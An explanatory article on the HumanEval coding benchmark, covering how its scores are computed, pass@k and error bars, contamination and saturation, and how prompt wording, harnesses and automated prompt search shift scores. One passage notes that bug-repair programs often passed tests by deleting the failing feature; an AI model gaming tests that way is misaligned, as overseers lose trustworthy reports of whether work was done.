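# HumanEval: how prompting shapes its scores, which tests followed it, and whether they measure coding ability

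## What HumanEval asks and how a score is produced

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems for measuring how well a language model writes code. OpenAI released it in July 2021 alongside Codex, a GPT language model further trained on public code from GitHub. Each problem consists of the opening lines of a function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result against tests that the model does not see. The usual score is the percentage of problems a model gets right in a single attempt. Codex scored 28.8%. Scores have risen steeply since then, only partly because models have become better at programming.

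### Why OpenAI wrote the problems by hand

OpenAI's engineers and researchers wrote new problems for HumanEval, although sets of programming problems already existed in 2021, because Codex might have seen solutions to the existing ones during training. Its training data was 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories on GitHub (a repository is one project's store of code). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced both Codex and HumanEval, reports that more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a competition site that had supplied part of a test called APPS. A model trained on GitHub could therefore do well on APPS by recalling answers.

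This kept out copied problems but not familiar ones. One item, for example, is to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, which most introductory courses cover. The protection was also temporary, because OpenAI put the items on GitHub. The dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, warns that future collections of GitHub code will probably include them.

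Chen and colleagues also had to decide how to grade the code. Researchers had mostly scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution, either exactly or with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that comes from machine translation. But many different programs can do the same job, and a wrong program can differ from a right one by a single character. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for Codex's answers, the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily on the four items they plotted, and wrong programs often scored higher. They therefore ran the code on unit tests, small checks that each feed the function an input and compare its output with the expected one. They point out that programmers judge each other's code in much the same way.

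### One item, from prompt to verdict

One of the easiest items concerns a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. In paraphrase, and with the first of its two examples, the model receives this:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Give back the list with 1 added to every element.
    >>> incr_list([1, 2, 3])
    [2, 3, 4]
    """
```

The first line is the signature, which fixes the function's name and inputs. The text between the triple quotes is the docstring, Python's standard place for saying what a function does. (The second example applies the function to a list of nine numbers.) A correct answer takes one line, and Codex found it:

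```python
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

The dataset also contains a reference solution and a test function, neither of which is given to the model. The test function consists of assertions such as `assert candidate([4, 0]) == [5, 1]`, where `candidate` is the function the model wrote.

The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved this item in about 90% of its attempts. Its success rate was 17% on summing the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.5% on decoding a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. The items vary a lot in difficulty, at least for a 2021 model, although Chen and colleagues compared the set as a whole to easy interview questions.

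The software that carries an item from prompt to verdict is the harness. A tester makes choices at every stage of it.

Producing a score starts with building the prompt. Chen and colleagues gave Codex the header (any imports or helper functions that come first), the signature and the docstring. This suited Codex, which was trained to continue text. Chat models are trained to respond to requests, so later harnesses add one. Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, a version that the UK government hosts, puts an instruction before each item to implement the function and return only its code. Testers can replace this instruction, and its wording alone can change the score.

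Then the model generates its answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The tester sets the temperature, which controls how often the model draws something other than the most probable token. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. Chen and colleagues also limited the draw to the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Codex did not stop when it finished a function, so they cut the text at the first new line that began with `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or the comment sign `#`. A course assignment, Northeastern University's *Programming Capabilities*, omits the comment sign from that list and caps each answer at 300 tokens. Both sets of rules can make a correct program fail, for instance by removing a helper function that the model put after the main one.

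Next, the harness has to extract the code from the model's response. OpenAI's *human-eval*, the original harness, expects only the continuation of the prompt. Chat models often return the whole function in a formatted block with remarks around it, and EvalScope, another harness, extracts the code from such blocks. Extraction errors and programming errors are indistinguishable in the final score.

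Finally, the copy of OpenAI's harness on Hugging Face joins the prompt, the model's continuation and the tests into a single program and runs it. The result is recorded as passed, timed out or failed, and any error counts as a failure. The time limit is four seconds by default in EvalScope and five in the Northeastern assignment. OpenAI warns that correct programs can fail on a computer that is short of memory.

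Items have 7.7 tests on average, and one failed test fails the item. Chen and colleagues printed eight of Codex's attempts at the prime-number item, and three of them were right. The other five all score zero. Four of them treat 1 as a prime, even though the last example in the docstring shows that it isn't, and the fifth contains only a placeholder.

### From verdicts to pass@k

A model that samples at random may solve an item on one attempt and miss it on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 samples per item, 32,800 programs for the full set, and reported pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k samples passes all the tests. Earlier work had drawn exactly k samples and counted the items with a success, but that figure jumps about from run to run. Drawing a larger number n gives a steadier one. If c of the n samples pass, the estimate for the item is

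$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and pass@k is its average over all the items. The top of the fraction counts the ways to choose k samples from the failures alone, and the bottom counts the ways to choose k from all n. The fraction is thus the chance that a random handful of k contains no success.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at an item, 3 pass, and the tester wants pass@5. There are 21 ways to choose five attempts from the seven failures and 252 ways to choose five from all ten. The chance that all five fail is therefore 21/252, or 0.083, so pass@5 is 0.917.

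A simpler formula takes the success rate of 3 in 10 and computes the chance that at least one of five independent attempts passes, $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.832$. This estimate is too low on average because it amounts to putting each sample back before drawing the next, so the same failure can turn up twice. The gap shrinks as n grows, so a tester using this formula could raise a model's score just by drawing more samples, but it does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. Chen and colleagues prove that the first formula is correct on average. If the model's true chance of success is p, the expected value of the estimate is exactly $1-(1-p)^k$ for any n of at least k. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, the share of samples that pass.

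(In practice no one computes those binomials directly. With 200 samples and k = 100 the bottom one has 59 digits. The fraction equals the product of $1 - k/i$ for i from n−c+1 to n, which in the example is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10, and OpenAI's code multiplies such terms one by one.)

The best sampling temperature depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples help when only one of a hundred has to pass. A model's pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore come from different temperatures.

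These are the main results from 2021:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.4% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-3 was OpenAI's general-purpose model, with no special training on code. GPT-J was a freely available model whose training text included about 8% GitHub code, which was apparently enough to raise its score well above zero. The pass@100 column is easy to over-read because it gives the success rate of someone who already has the tests and can use them to pick a correct solution from a hundred candidates. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the Codex-S sample with the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5% of the problems.

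Codex-S is an early case of a score going up as training came to resemble the test. Chen and colleagues suspected that ordinary GitHub files, full of scripts and configuration, were poor preparation for writing isolated functions. They took 10,000 problems from competition and interview-practice sites, rearranged them into HumanEval's form, and added about 40,000 more from the functions of open-source projects. They dropped any problem that Codex failed a hundred times in a row and trained on the rest, which raised the score by nine points. The gain does not show how much the model had learned about programming in general and how much about this kind of exercise. There was nothing improper about the training, though, and Codex-S may well have been the better tool for writing short functions.

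By 2025 OpenAI's models had reached the mid-90s, with GPT-4.1 at 94.5% and o3-mini at 96.3% in *simple-evals*, the company's public collection of results.

### How precise a score on 164 items can be

One item is worth 0.61 percentage points, so a lead of two points is a lead of about three problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for deciding whether such a lead means anything. The starting point is to treat the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of problems that the testers might have written. With one attempt per item, a score s on n items then has a standard error (the typical distance between the score and its value over the whole pool) of

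$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a HumanEval score is about 4 points at 50% and about 1.7 points near 95%. For a score near 95%, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 92% to 98%. Most of the scores that companies quoted for their leading models in 2025 fall within that range.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they attempt the same items, because the same items tend to be hard for both. Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each item. Suppose model A solves 156 items and model B solves 152, a gap of 2.4 points, with six items that only A solves and two that only B solves. The standard error of the gap is then 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 if only the two totals are known. Even with the smaller standard error, chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

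The formula becomes unreliable for scores near 100%. A model that solved all 164 items would get a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty about its ability, and at a score of 99.3% the confidence interval extends past 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that error bars of this type are usually much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, so 1.7 points is, if anything, an underestimate. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones.

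Part of the uncertainty in a HumanEval score comes from which 164 problems OpenAI happened to write, and part from the randomness in the model's answers. Sampling more answers per problem reduces only the second part, but it is still worth doing because *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this part is typically the larger of the two.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

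### What else can raise a score

Random error can push scores up or down, so it doesn't explain the long rise from 28.8%. Four terms come up often in arguments about that rise.

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. OpenAI wrote HumanEval to avoid contamination, but publishing the answers made it likely for every later model.

A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, name HumanEval as an example. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that noise alone would produce, and by this measure 29 of the 60 tests they studied were highly saturated. Tests with more items were less saturated. They also note that saturation can be good news if models really have mastered the task.

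Whether HumanEval scores measure coding ability is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short, self-contained functions from clear descriptions. Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval, wrote that coding involves much more, including writing tests and debugging. A score of 95% can therefore be an accurate measure of how well a model writes short functions but little evidence of how well it would do a programmer's daily work.

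Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise for it. HumanEval has been exposed to this problem since companies began quoting its scores to compare their models. A model's score can rise in at least four ways without the model gaining any new skill.

The mildest way to raise a score is better elicitation, which means using prompts and settings that bring out what the model could already do. This can make a score more accurate, since a clumsy prompt hides ability, but it makes comparisons unfair between models that had different amounts of help. *simple-evals* contains a possible example. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.4% on HumanEval and its smaller o4-mini scored 97.3%, although o3 did better on the general-knowledge and science tests in the same list. The gap of about ten points is more than three standard errors, and OpenAI gives no reason for it. o3's way of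 answering may fit the harness poorly, or the two models may really differ in coding skill.

A tester can also raise a score by trying many settings and reporting the best result. Chen and colleagues did this on a small scale for a competing model, GPT-J, when they reported the better of its results at two temperatures. The gain grows with the number of settings tried. If ten settings are equally good and their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best result will be about 1.5 points above their common average.

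Seeing the problems during training raises a model's score more directly. A model can reproduce a solution it has seen, and one that has seen many similar problems has an easier task than the test's designers intended.

Finally, the tests can be too weak to catch errors. With fewer than eight tests per item, a program can fail on an empty list or a negative number and still pass, so other researchers later built HumanEval+, a version with many more tests. Chen and colleagues knew of this danger from earlier research on automatic bug repair. In that research, a program searched for changes that would make broken software pass its tests, and most of the changes that passed did so by deleting the failing feature.

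## How the wording and format of a prompt change the score

A harness usually puts the same text around every item, so one line of wording can affect all 164 results. In 2023, for example, BigCode, an open collaboration of researchers, released StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed code from GitHub. StarCoder solved 33.6% of the items in their plain form and 40.8% when its developers put a file name and a comment announcing a correct solution before each item. This gain of seven points is nearly as large as the one Codex got from extra training on tens of thousands of HumanEval-like problems.

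*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) attributes the gain to the model having often left the function empty without the added lines. An empty function is a reasonable output for a model trained on GitHub code, because programming courses publish exercise files in which a function has a signature, a description and no body, and a HumanEval item looks similar. The added lines make the text look like a file of answers instead.

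The same habit can also lower a score sharply. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) put an irrelevant function before each item. The function combined the signature and docstring of another HumanEval item, chosen at random, with a body of one useless line, such as `pass`, which does nothing in Python. With `pass`, Codex's score fell from 32.9% to 3.0%, and 92.7% of its answers contained the word. With four other useless lines, it scored between 2.4% and 10.6%. CodeGen, a smaller model from Salesforce, fell from 25.6% to 11.0% or less in every case.

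Even when nothing preceded the items, 9.7% of Codex's answers contained `pass`. Some of those uses may be legitimate, but the figure fits Li and colleagues' explanation for StarCoder. Jones and Steinhardt also tried a subtler distraction, a function that began with lines of the correct solution and then went wrong. Codex often included pieces of the wrong part in its own answer. Even some of its correct answers contained the pointless loop from the example.

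Codex had not lost the ability to program when it scored 3.0%, so a low score under a single prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. A high score is stronger evidence that a model has the skill, at least when the added text contains nothing about the answers. A comment announcing a correct solution, for example, does not show the model how to write one.

### Temperature and wording together

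StarCoder and Codex were both models that continue text, and their developers could fix the empty functions with one well-chosen hint. Most changes of wording have less predictable effects. Döderlein, Kouadio and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2*, made 18 altered versions of the HumanEval prompts. They deleted the description or the examples, translated the text into French, removed a share of the words, hid the function's name, or added a line at the top of the file. They tested Codex and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, with these results for pass@1 at the default temperature:

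| Prompt | Copilot | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| Description deleted | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Examples deleted | 30.5% | 17.9% |
| Description in French | 26.2% | 16.6% |
| 80% of words removed, least important first | 22.6% | 17.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" added | 15.9% | 13.5% |
| "Complexity" added | 16.5% | 22.9% |
| Python's creator named as author | 22.0% | 23.7% |

Ten of the 18 changes lowered Copilot's score significantly. Deleting the description predictably lowered it. Much more surprisingly, naming an author at the top of the file lowered Copilot's score by between 9 and 13 points but raised Codex's by one or two. Codex's gain did not depend on the author's fame, since the name of Döderlein, the study's first author, raised its score slightly more than that of Guido van Rossum, who created Python.

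Temperature mattered more than any of this. Codex's default was 1.0, a poor choice for a single attempt, and lowering it to 0.2 raised the score on the original prompt from 22.4% to 38.8%. Copilot did not let users set the temperature. The best fixed combination for a single attempt was a temperature of zero and a prompt ending in an unfinished comment, "Complexity:", which the model would complete before writing any code. With it, Codex solved 52.7% of the items on a single attempt. Its pass@100 was only 56.1%, compared with 98.8% for the original prompt at the default temperature, because the hundred answers are nearly identical at a temperature of zero.

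Döderlein and colleagues also chose the best prompt separately for each item. At temperature zero, this gave a pass@1 of 75.0%, and their highest pass@1 was 79.3%. These figures should be read with the same caution as pass@100, because choosing the prompt depends on knowing which answers passed. Ten attempts with the original prompt solved 71.7% of the items, so the 75.0% is weak evidence of how well anyone could do by choosing a good prompt in advance.

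The 52.7% comes from one prompt for all items, so it does not have this problem in the same form, but the researchers still picked the best of many combinations they tried on the same 164 items. A gain of that size is too large to be luck, but it might not carry over to other problems. Döderlein and colleagues tested two of their changes on more than 300 problems from LeetCode, a site for interview practice. Deleting the description had the opposite effect to the one it had on HumanEval, raising Codex's score on the Python problems from 30.3% to 41.0%. Hiding the function's name cut it to 16.3%. LeetCode problems are widely available online, and Codex may have recognised them by name, in which case the description was only a distraction.

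The researchers repeated the work with StarCoder2, an openly available successor to StarCoder, and found the same sensitivity to temperature and prompt. But all three systems are now old, and chat models get an explicit request along with the problem.

### The same words in a tidier layout

HumanEval's prompts are untidy. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) found examples introduced by several different headings (in one case "for examble"), many improvised arrows between inputs and outputs, two items whose examples do not match the function signature, and a leftover note asking for more test cases. To test whether a consistent layout would help, they sorted each item's text into labelled fields in JSON, Markdown and YAML, without correcting the wording. For another version, they had Mistral-7B, a small open model, rewrite the docstrings to make them clearer.

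GPT-4o then answered every item ten times in each version, for a total of 8,200 runs. Every run used the model's default settings and the same short instruction.

| Version | Mean pass rate | Items solved 10 times out of 10 | Items failed 10 times out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.901 | 79.9% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 0.890 | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Original | 0.886 | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| YAML | 0.873 | 73.2% | 5.5% |
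| Rewritten docstrings | 0.748 | 63.4% | 18.3% |

The gains of JSON and Markdown over the original were not statistically significant, but the drop for the rewritten docstrings was (p = 0.002 in the comparison with JSON, for example). Thureck and colleagues used a test that treats the versions as sets of unrelated problems, although they all contain the same 164 items. The item-by-item comparison that Miller recommends would have been more sensitive and might have detected a benefit of JSON, though a small one, since 1.5 points is between two and three items. The clearer benefit was in consistency, as GPT-4o's ten answers to an item resembled each other more when the prompt was in JSON or YAML.

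Thureck and colleagues suggest that the rewriting lowered the score so much because Mistral-7B may have moved the text toward its own style and away from GPT-4o's. The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation, that the rewriting removed or changed requirements, which no model could then guess. GPT-4o failed about 30 of the rewritten items on all ten attempts, compared with 6 of the originals, whereas an unfamiliar style would more plausibly lower the pass rate a little on many items. The researchers checked only a sample of the rewritten text. The damage here was accidental, though other researchers have since altered docstrings on purpose to make new tests. Anyone who uses a model to "improve" test prompts should check that each still describes the same function.

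### Output format, persona and urgency

That experiment used JSON to lay out the question. Companies that build software on language models more often ask for the answer in JSON, so that another program can read it. They may also give the model a role and stress that the task is important. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested all three together on HumanEval+, the version with many more tests.

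The prompts varied in answer format, persona and urgency, with three settings for each. The answer could be free-form, in JSON or in XML tags. The prompt assigned no persona, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. It conveyed no urgency, included a moderate request for care, or described an emergency in which production was down and jobs were at stake. Five OpenAI models answered every item once under each of the 27 combinations.

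| Model | No additions | Lowest of 27 | Highest of 27 | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 6.1 |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% | 31.7 |

Part of each range is due to chance. If 27 prompts were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and the worst would typically be about six points apart. Chance alone could explain GPT-4.1's whole range. The ranges of the two GPT-4o models are about twice as wide and harder to explain that way.

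The persona made almost no difference, changing the score of each of the four standard models by less than 1.7 points when averaged over the other settings. Urgency and XML each raised the GPT-4o models' scores by a few points, while JSON lowered them by two to three points on average.

Jadhav and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the effects add up. They forecast the score for each full combination by starting from the plain prompt's score and adding the change that each factor made on its own. The interaction is what remains when the forecast is subtracted from the actual score:

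$$I = Y_{\text{actual}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{persona}} + \Delta_{\text{urgency}})$$

GPT-4o-mini scored 73.8% with the plain prompt. JSON alone added 5.5 points, and the separate effects of the expert persona and moderate urgency total another 6.1. If these effects simply added up, the combined prompt would score 85.4%. It actually scored 73.2%, an interaction of −12.2 points, the largest in the study. The average interaction over the eight full combinations was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but slightly above zero for both GPT-4.1 models.

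The 12.2-point shortfall, which Jadhav and colleagues call degradation and translate into about 20 additional failing solutions, is relative to the forecast. Compared with the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved only one fewer problem. Its scores under the eight full combinations ranged from 73.2% to 84.8%, mostly above the plain prompt's 73.8%. GPT-4o never scored lower with all three additions than with none.

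A negative interaction also has a dull explanation. Suppose the plain prompt makes a model fail a few items for some avoidable reason, such as an answer in a form that the harness cannot read, and suppose that either a format instruction or a request for care prevents this. Each addition then raises the score when it is used alone, but the two together cannot rescue the same items twice. The formula makes the problem worse. Each Δ is a score minus the plain score, so the plain score enters the interaction with a weight of plus two:

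$$I = Y_{\text{actual}} - Y_{\text{format}} - Y_{\text{persona}} - Y_{\text{urgency}} + 2\,Y_{\text{base}}$$

If a fault lowers only the plain score by x points, all eight interactions are 2x points too low. For GPT-4o-mini, a fault that made the plain prompt fail about six more items would account for the entire average interaction of −7.6. The data do not prove such a fault. But the forecasts for GPT-4o go as high as 94.5%, and the model never scored above 87.8% with any prompt, so adding the effects was probably unrealistic.

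The significance tests are inconclusive. One compares GPT-4o-mini's best single addition, the emergency (82.9%), with its worst full combination (73.2%) and gives p = 0.004. Picking the best and worst results and then testing the difference makes a small p-value much more likely. Comparing JSON alone with the same combination gives p = 0.076.

### Why o3-mini scored 59.8%

o3-mini is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out hidden working before it answers. It got 59.8% with the plain prompt and at least 77% with any addition at all, even if the addition was only a persona. Jadhav and colleagues think that a required output format gives the model a template that complements its reasoning. That could account for some benefit of JSON and XML, but a persona is not a template.

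Lack of skill doesn't plausibly explain the model's lower score with the plain prompt. With the best prompt, it solved 91.5% of the same items against the same tests, about 52 more items than with the plain one. OpenAI reports a score of 96.3% for the model on the original HumanEval.

The token limit is a more plausible explanation. o3-mini had 4,096 tokens for its hidden reasoning and its answer together, and a model that uses them all on reasoning returns no code. But the limit was the same for all 27 prompts, so it could explain the gap only if the plain prompt led to much longer reasoning, and it is hard to see why naming a developer would shorten it. The study doesn't report how many answers hit the limit, which would settle the question.

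The more likely cause is the combination of the plain prompt and the way the harness extracted code. Jadhav and colleagues built each message from the urgency text, the format instructions and the benchmark function. With no urgency and no required format, the model apparently received little more than unfinished code, with no persona to suggest what to do with it. It might return only the missing lines, explain the function, or present several versions. For free-form answers, the harness looked for a marked code block and then for a function definition, so it would miss a bare function body. The harness used the same procedure when the prompt contained only a persona or an urgent request, so the procedure was not broken in general. The added line probably led the model to answer in a form the harness could extract.

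Jadhav and colleagues could check this because they logged how their software extracted each answer. Without such a log, the 31.7-point range is better evidence about the test harness than about how o3-mini programs.

### More detail in the description

The prompt changes described so far left the amount of useful information about the task unchanged, except for the deleted and rewritten descriptions, which lowered scores the most. Adding information is a different kind of change because it can make the problem itself easier.

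Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, gave GPT-4.1 each problem with its reference solution and had it write a step-by-step description of how to implement the function. Another model then condensed the description to various lengths. The descriptions replaced the original problem statement, and the researchers tested eight open models on them. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a coding model from Alibaba, had these scores:

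| Description | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| None, signature only | 28.0% |
| Up to 50 words | 79.9% |
| Up to 100 words | 86.0% |
| Up to 200 words | 92.1% |
| Full step-by-step description | 86.0% |
| Original docstring | 86.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 50 words. The model does about as well with the original docstring as with a complete recipe, which suggests that HumanEval's descriptions already contain nearly everything this model can use. It solved nine more items with the 200-word version than with the original docstring, perhaps because the longer version spelled out special cases that the original left vague. Zi and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions can overload a model. Each figure comes from one run, though, so the peak at 200 words may be partly due to chance.

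The results were different on ParEval, a set of scientific computing problems. On the part that requires OpenMP, a system for running a program on several processor cores at once, the same model scored 66.7% with the original prompts and 96.7% with the full descriptions. The descriptions came from the reference solutions, so much of the design work was already done. The researchers also edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 OpenMP descriptions because the model could not yet solve the problems reliably from them, which partly guaranteed a high score. Zi and colleagues argue that models can handle harder tasks when the prompt contains enough detail, but this result shows only that the model can turn a detailed plan into working parallel code, which is a narrower skill than inventing the plan.

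The bare signature, which gives only a function's name and inputs, was enough to solve about 46 problems (28.0%). Some names indicate what the function should do, and others may have been familiar from training.

### One model, two scores

Published scores for the same model disagree, as we would expect if prompts and harnesses can affect them this much. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored between 84.8% and 90.9% on HumanEval+. *ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training a small model to correct its own code, lists GPT-4.1 at 78.88% for comparison.

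The difference changes which model ranks higher. ReflexiCoder-8B, the small model, scored 87.20% in a single attempt. It beats GPT-4.1 by more than eight points in the paper's own table, but would rank below it using the 89.6% GPT-4.1 scored with the other study's plain prompt.

The kind of wording changes that Jadhav and colleagues tested probably cannot explain the gap, because GPT-4.1 scored almost six points above 78.88% even with the worst of their 27 prompts. They used greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) and capped each answer at 512 tokens. The cap can only lower scores, so it does not explain why their figures are higher.

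Jiang and colleagues used the EvalChemy harness and say that they ran the open models with the prompt formats and settings that the developers recommend. They report little more than the name of the harness for GPT-4.1. Its score of 78.88% is not possible with one attempt at each of 164 items, since the nearest possible scores are 78.66% and 79.27%. The figure may be an average over repeated runs, a score on fewer items (127 out of 161 would give 78.88%), or a misprint.

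Other results in the same table also make it hard to believe that 78.88% reflects GPT-4.1's skill. The model scored 96.34% on the original HumanEval, so a drop to 78.88% would mean that the stricter tests found errors in about 29 of its solutions. That is a loss of 17 points, while most of the open models in the table lose between 4 and 9. GPT-4.1 also scores a point below Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval+, yet it leads that model by 42.77% to 13.86% on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. A mismatch between the prompt and the method of extracting code seems the most likely cause, but a different version of the model or of the test set could also contribute.

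HumanEval+ has no single standard prompt. EvalPlus, the benchmark's own software, uses different prompts for chat models and for base models, which only continue text. According to its instructions, it may treat a base model as a chat model unless the user adds an option. A version of the items in Hugging Face's *Eval* collection asks for a self-contained script in a marked code block. For the original HumanEval, Zi and colleagues ask for only the body of the function. With so many formats, it is easy to pair a prompt with the wrong scoring software, which can fail correct code if it expects only a function body and gets a complete script, or the reverse.

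### Whether a tailored prompt is fair

There is a good case for tailoring the prompt. Programmers rephrase a request when the first answer is useless, such as when StarCoder returns an empty function, so a score from a prompt that nobody would keep using reflects a situation that rarely occurs. On this view, the added comment corrected a fault in the measurement, and 40.8% is a more accurate measure of StarCoder's ability than 33.6%.

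The opposing argument is that a tester, unlike a programmer with an unsolved problem, can run HumanEval's hidden tests after every change to the prompt and keep whatever raises the score. Thureck and colleagues cite Thomas Kosch and Sebastian Feger, who compare this practice to p-hacking, in which researchers rework an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. Kosch and Feger recommend that researchers commit to their prompts in advance and document every change.

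These positions imply different results on problems that weren't used to choose the prompt. If the prompt brings out real ability, it should help on those problems too. Prompt changes have a poor record of carrying over. Deleting the description had opposite effects on HumanEval and LeetCode, and adding an author's name had opposite effects on Codex and Copilot. The StarCoder comment has a better claim to bringing out real ability, because it addresses a known fault that would affect any exercise of the same form. It also gives the model no help with the algorithm, unlike the detailed descriptions of Zi and colleagues.

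A seven-point gain for one model can't establish its rank if no one looked for a similar fault in the others. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't fully solve this, because o3-mini with a plain prompt would rank far below models it can easily match. It would be fairer to spend the same effort on each model and to choose the prompts using other problems. HumanEval makes the latter difficult because all 164 of its problems count toward the score, and the temptation to tune prompts on them grows when a program can try hundreds automatically. Another option is to report results over many prompts. Zi and colleagues cite earlier work by Moran Mizrahi and colleagues, who recommended this after finding large differences in results between paraphrases of the same instruction.

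By this standard, 40.8% is a fair measure of how many HumanEval problems StarCoder could solve, but a poor reason to rank it above a model whose developers did not change the prompt.

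## Searching for better prompts and building scaffolds around the items

Tuning a prompt by hand is slow, so several groups have written programs that do it automatically. Others leave the prompt mostly unchanged and build a scaffold, a program around the model that adds steps such as writing tests, running the code and trying again. Both methods can raise a HumanEval score without changing the model. With one scaffold, GPT-4 reached 96.3% in 2023, the same score that o3-mini later got without one. How to interpret such a gain depends mostly on which problems, and how much of the grading, the search or scaffold had access to.

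### How a prompt search works

In automatic prompt search, a program generates several prompts, runs the model on a set of problems with each one, keeps the prompt that does best and makes new variations of it to try. *Prompt Alchemy* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of this kind called Prochemy.

For the HumanEval experiments, they searched on 20 other problems. Ten came from MBPP, another public set of short Python problems, and a language model wrote the other ten as variations on existing ones. The search starts from a plain instruction to write Python code for the task. In each round, a language model rewrites the current prompt ten times, and the model under test tries all 20 problems with each version. A problem counts for more if few of the prompts solve it:

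$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{number of prompts}}{\text{number of prompts that solve the problem}}$$

With ten prompts, a problem is worth 1 point if all of them solve it and 5 if only two do. The prompt with the highest total, or every prompt tied for it, goes on to the next round. The search stops when the top score has stayed the same for three rounds, or after ten rounds. The final prompt then stays fixed for every HumanEval item.

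One winning prompt told the model that it specialised in Python and instructed it to write code that would pass any tests provided, consider efficiency and accuracy, and explain the result. The prompt contains no information about any particular item.

The gains were small, at three to six items per model. GPT-3.5 went from 72.6% to 76.2%, Claude 3 Haiku from 76.8% to 79.3%, GPT-4o from 90.2% to 92.1%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 90.2% to 92.7%. None of these gains would be convincing alone. But all four models also improved on MBPP, where the search used HumanEval problems instead, and eight gains out of eight would be unlikely if the prompts made no difference.

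The size of the effect is harder to determine because Ye and colleagues report two baselines. GPT-4o scores 90.2% with the plain prompt in their main results, but 86.0% in a later comparison of Prochemy's components. This 4.2-point difference is more than twice the 1.9-point gain.

### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

A simpler search would try every prompt on HumanEval itself and report the highest score. That score would be too high on average, even if every run were conducted properly.

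Suppose a tester tries 27 prompts, as Jadhav and colleagues did, and suppose that all 27 are equally good. Each score differs from the true value by independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies about two standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will look about 3 points better than it is. That is five HumanEval items. The excess grows with the number of prompts, though slowly:

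| Prompts tried | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations | In points, if the noise is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.9 |

Chen and colleagues reported the better of two temperatures for GPT-J, which puts their result in the first row, where the bias is minor. A program can easily reach the last row. The same arithmetic applies when developers choose between versions of a model by benchmark score.

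Real prompts do differ in quality, so the winner is usually partly better and partly lucky. If true quality varies between prompts with standard deviation τ and the noise has standard deviation σ, and both are roughly normal, the share of a prompt's lead that should survive on new problems is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If both are 1.5 points, half of the lead should remain next time, so a prompt that scored 4 points above the average of all the prompts should score about 2 points above it.

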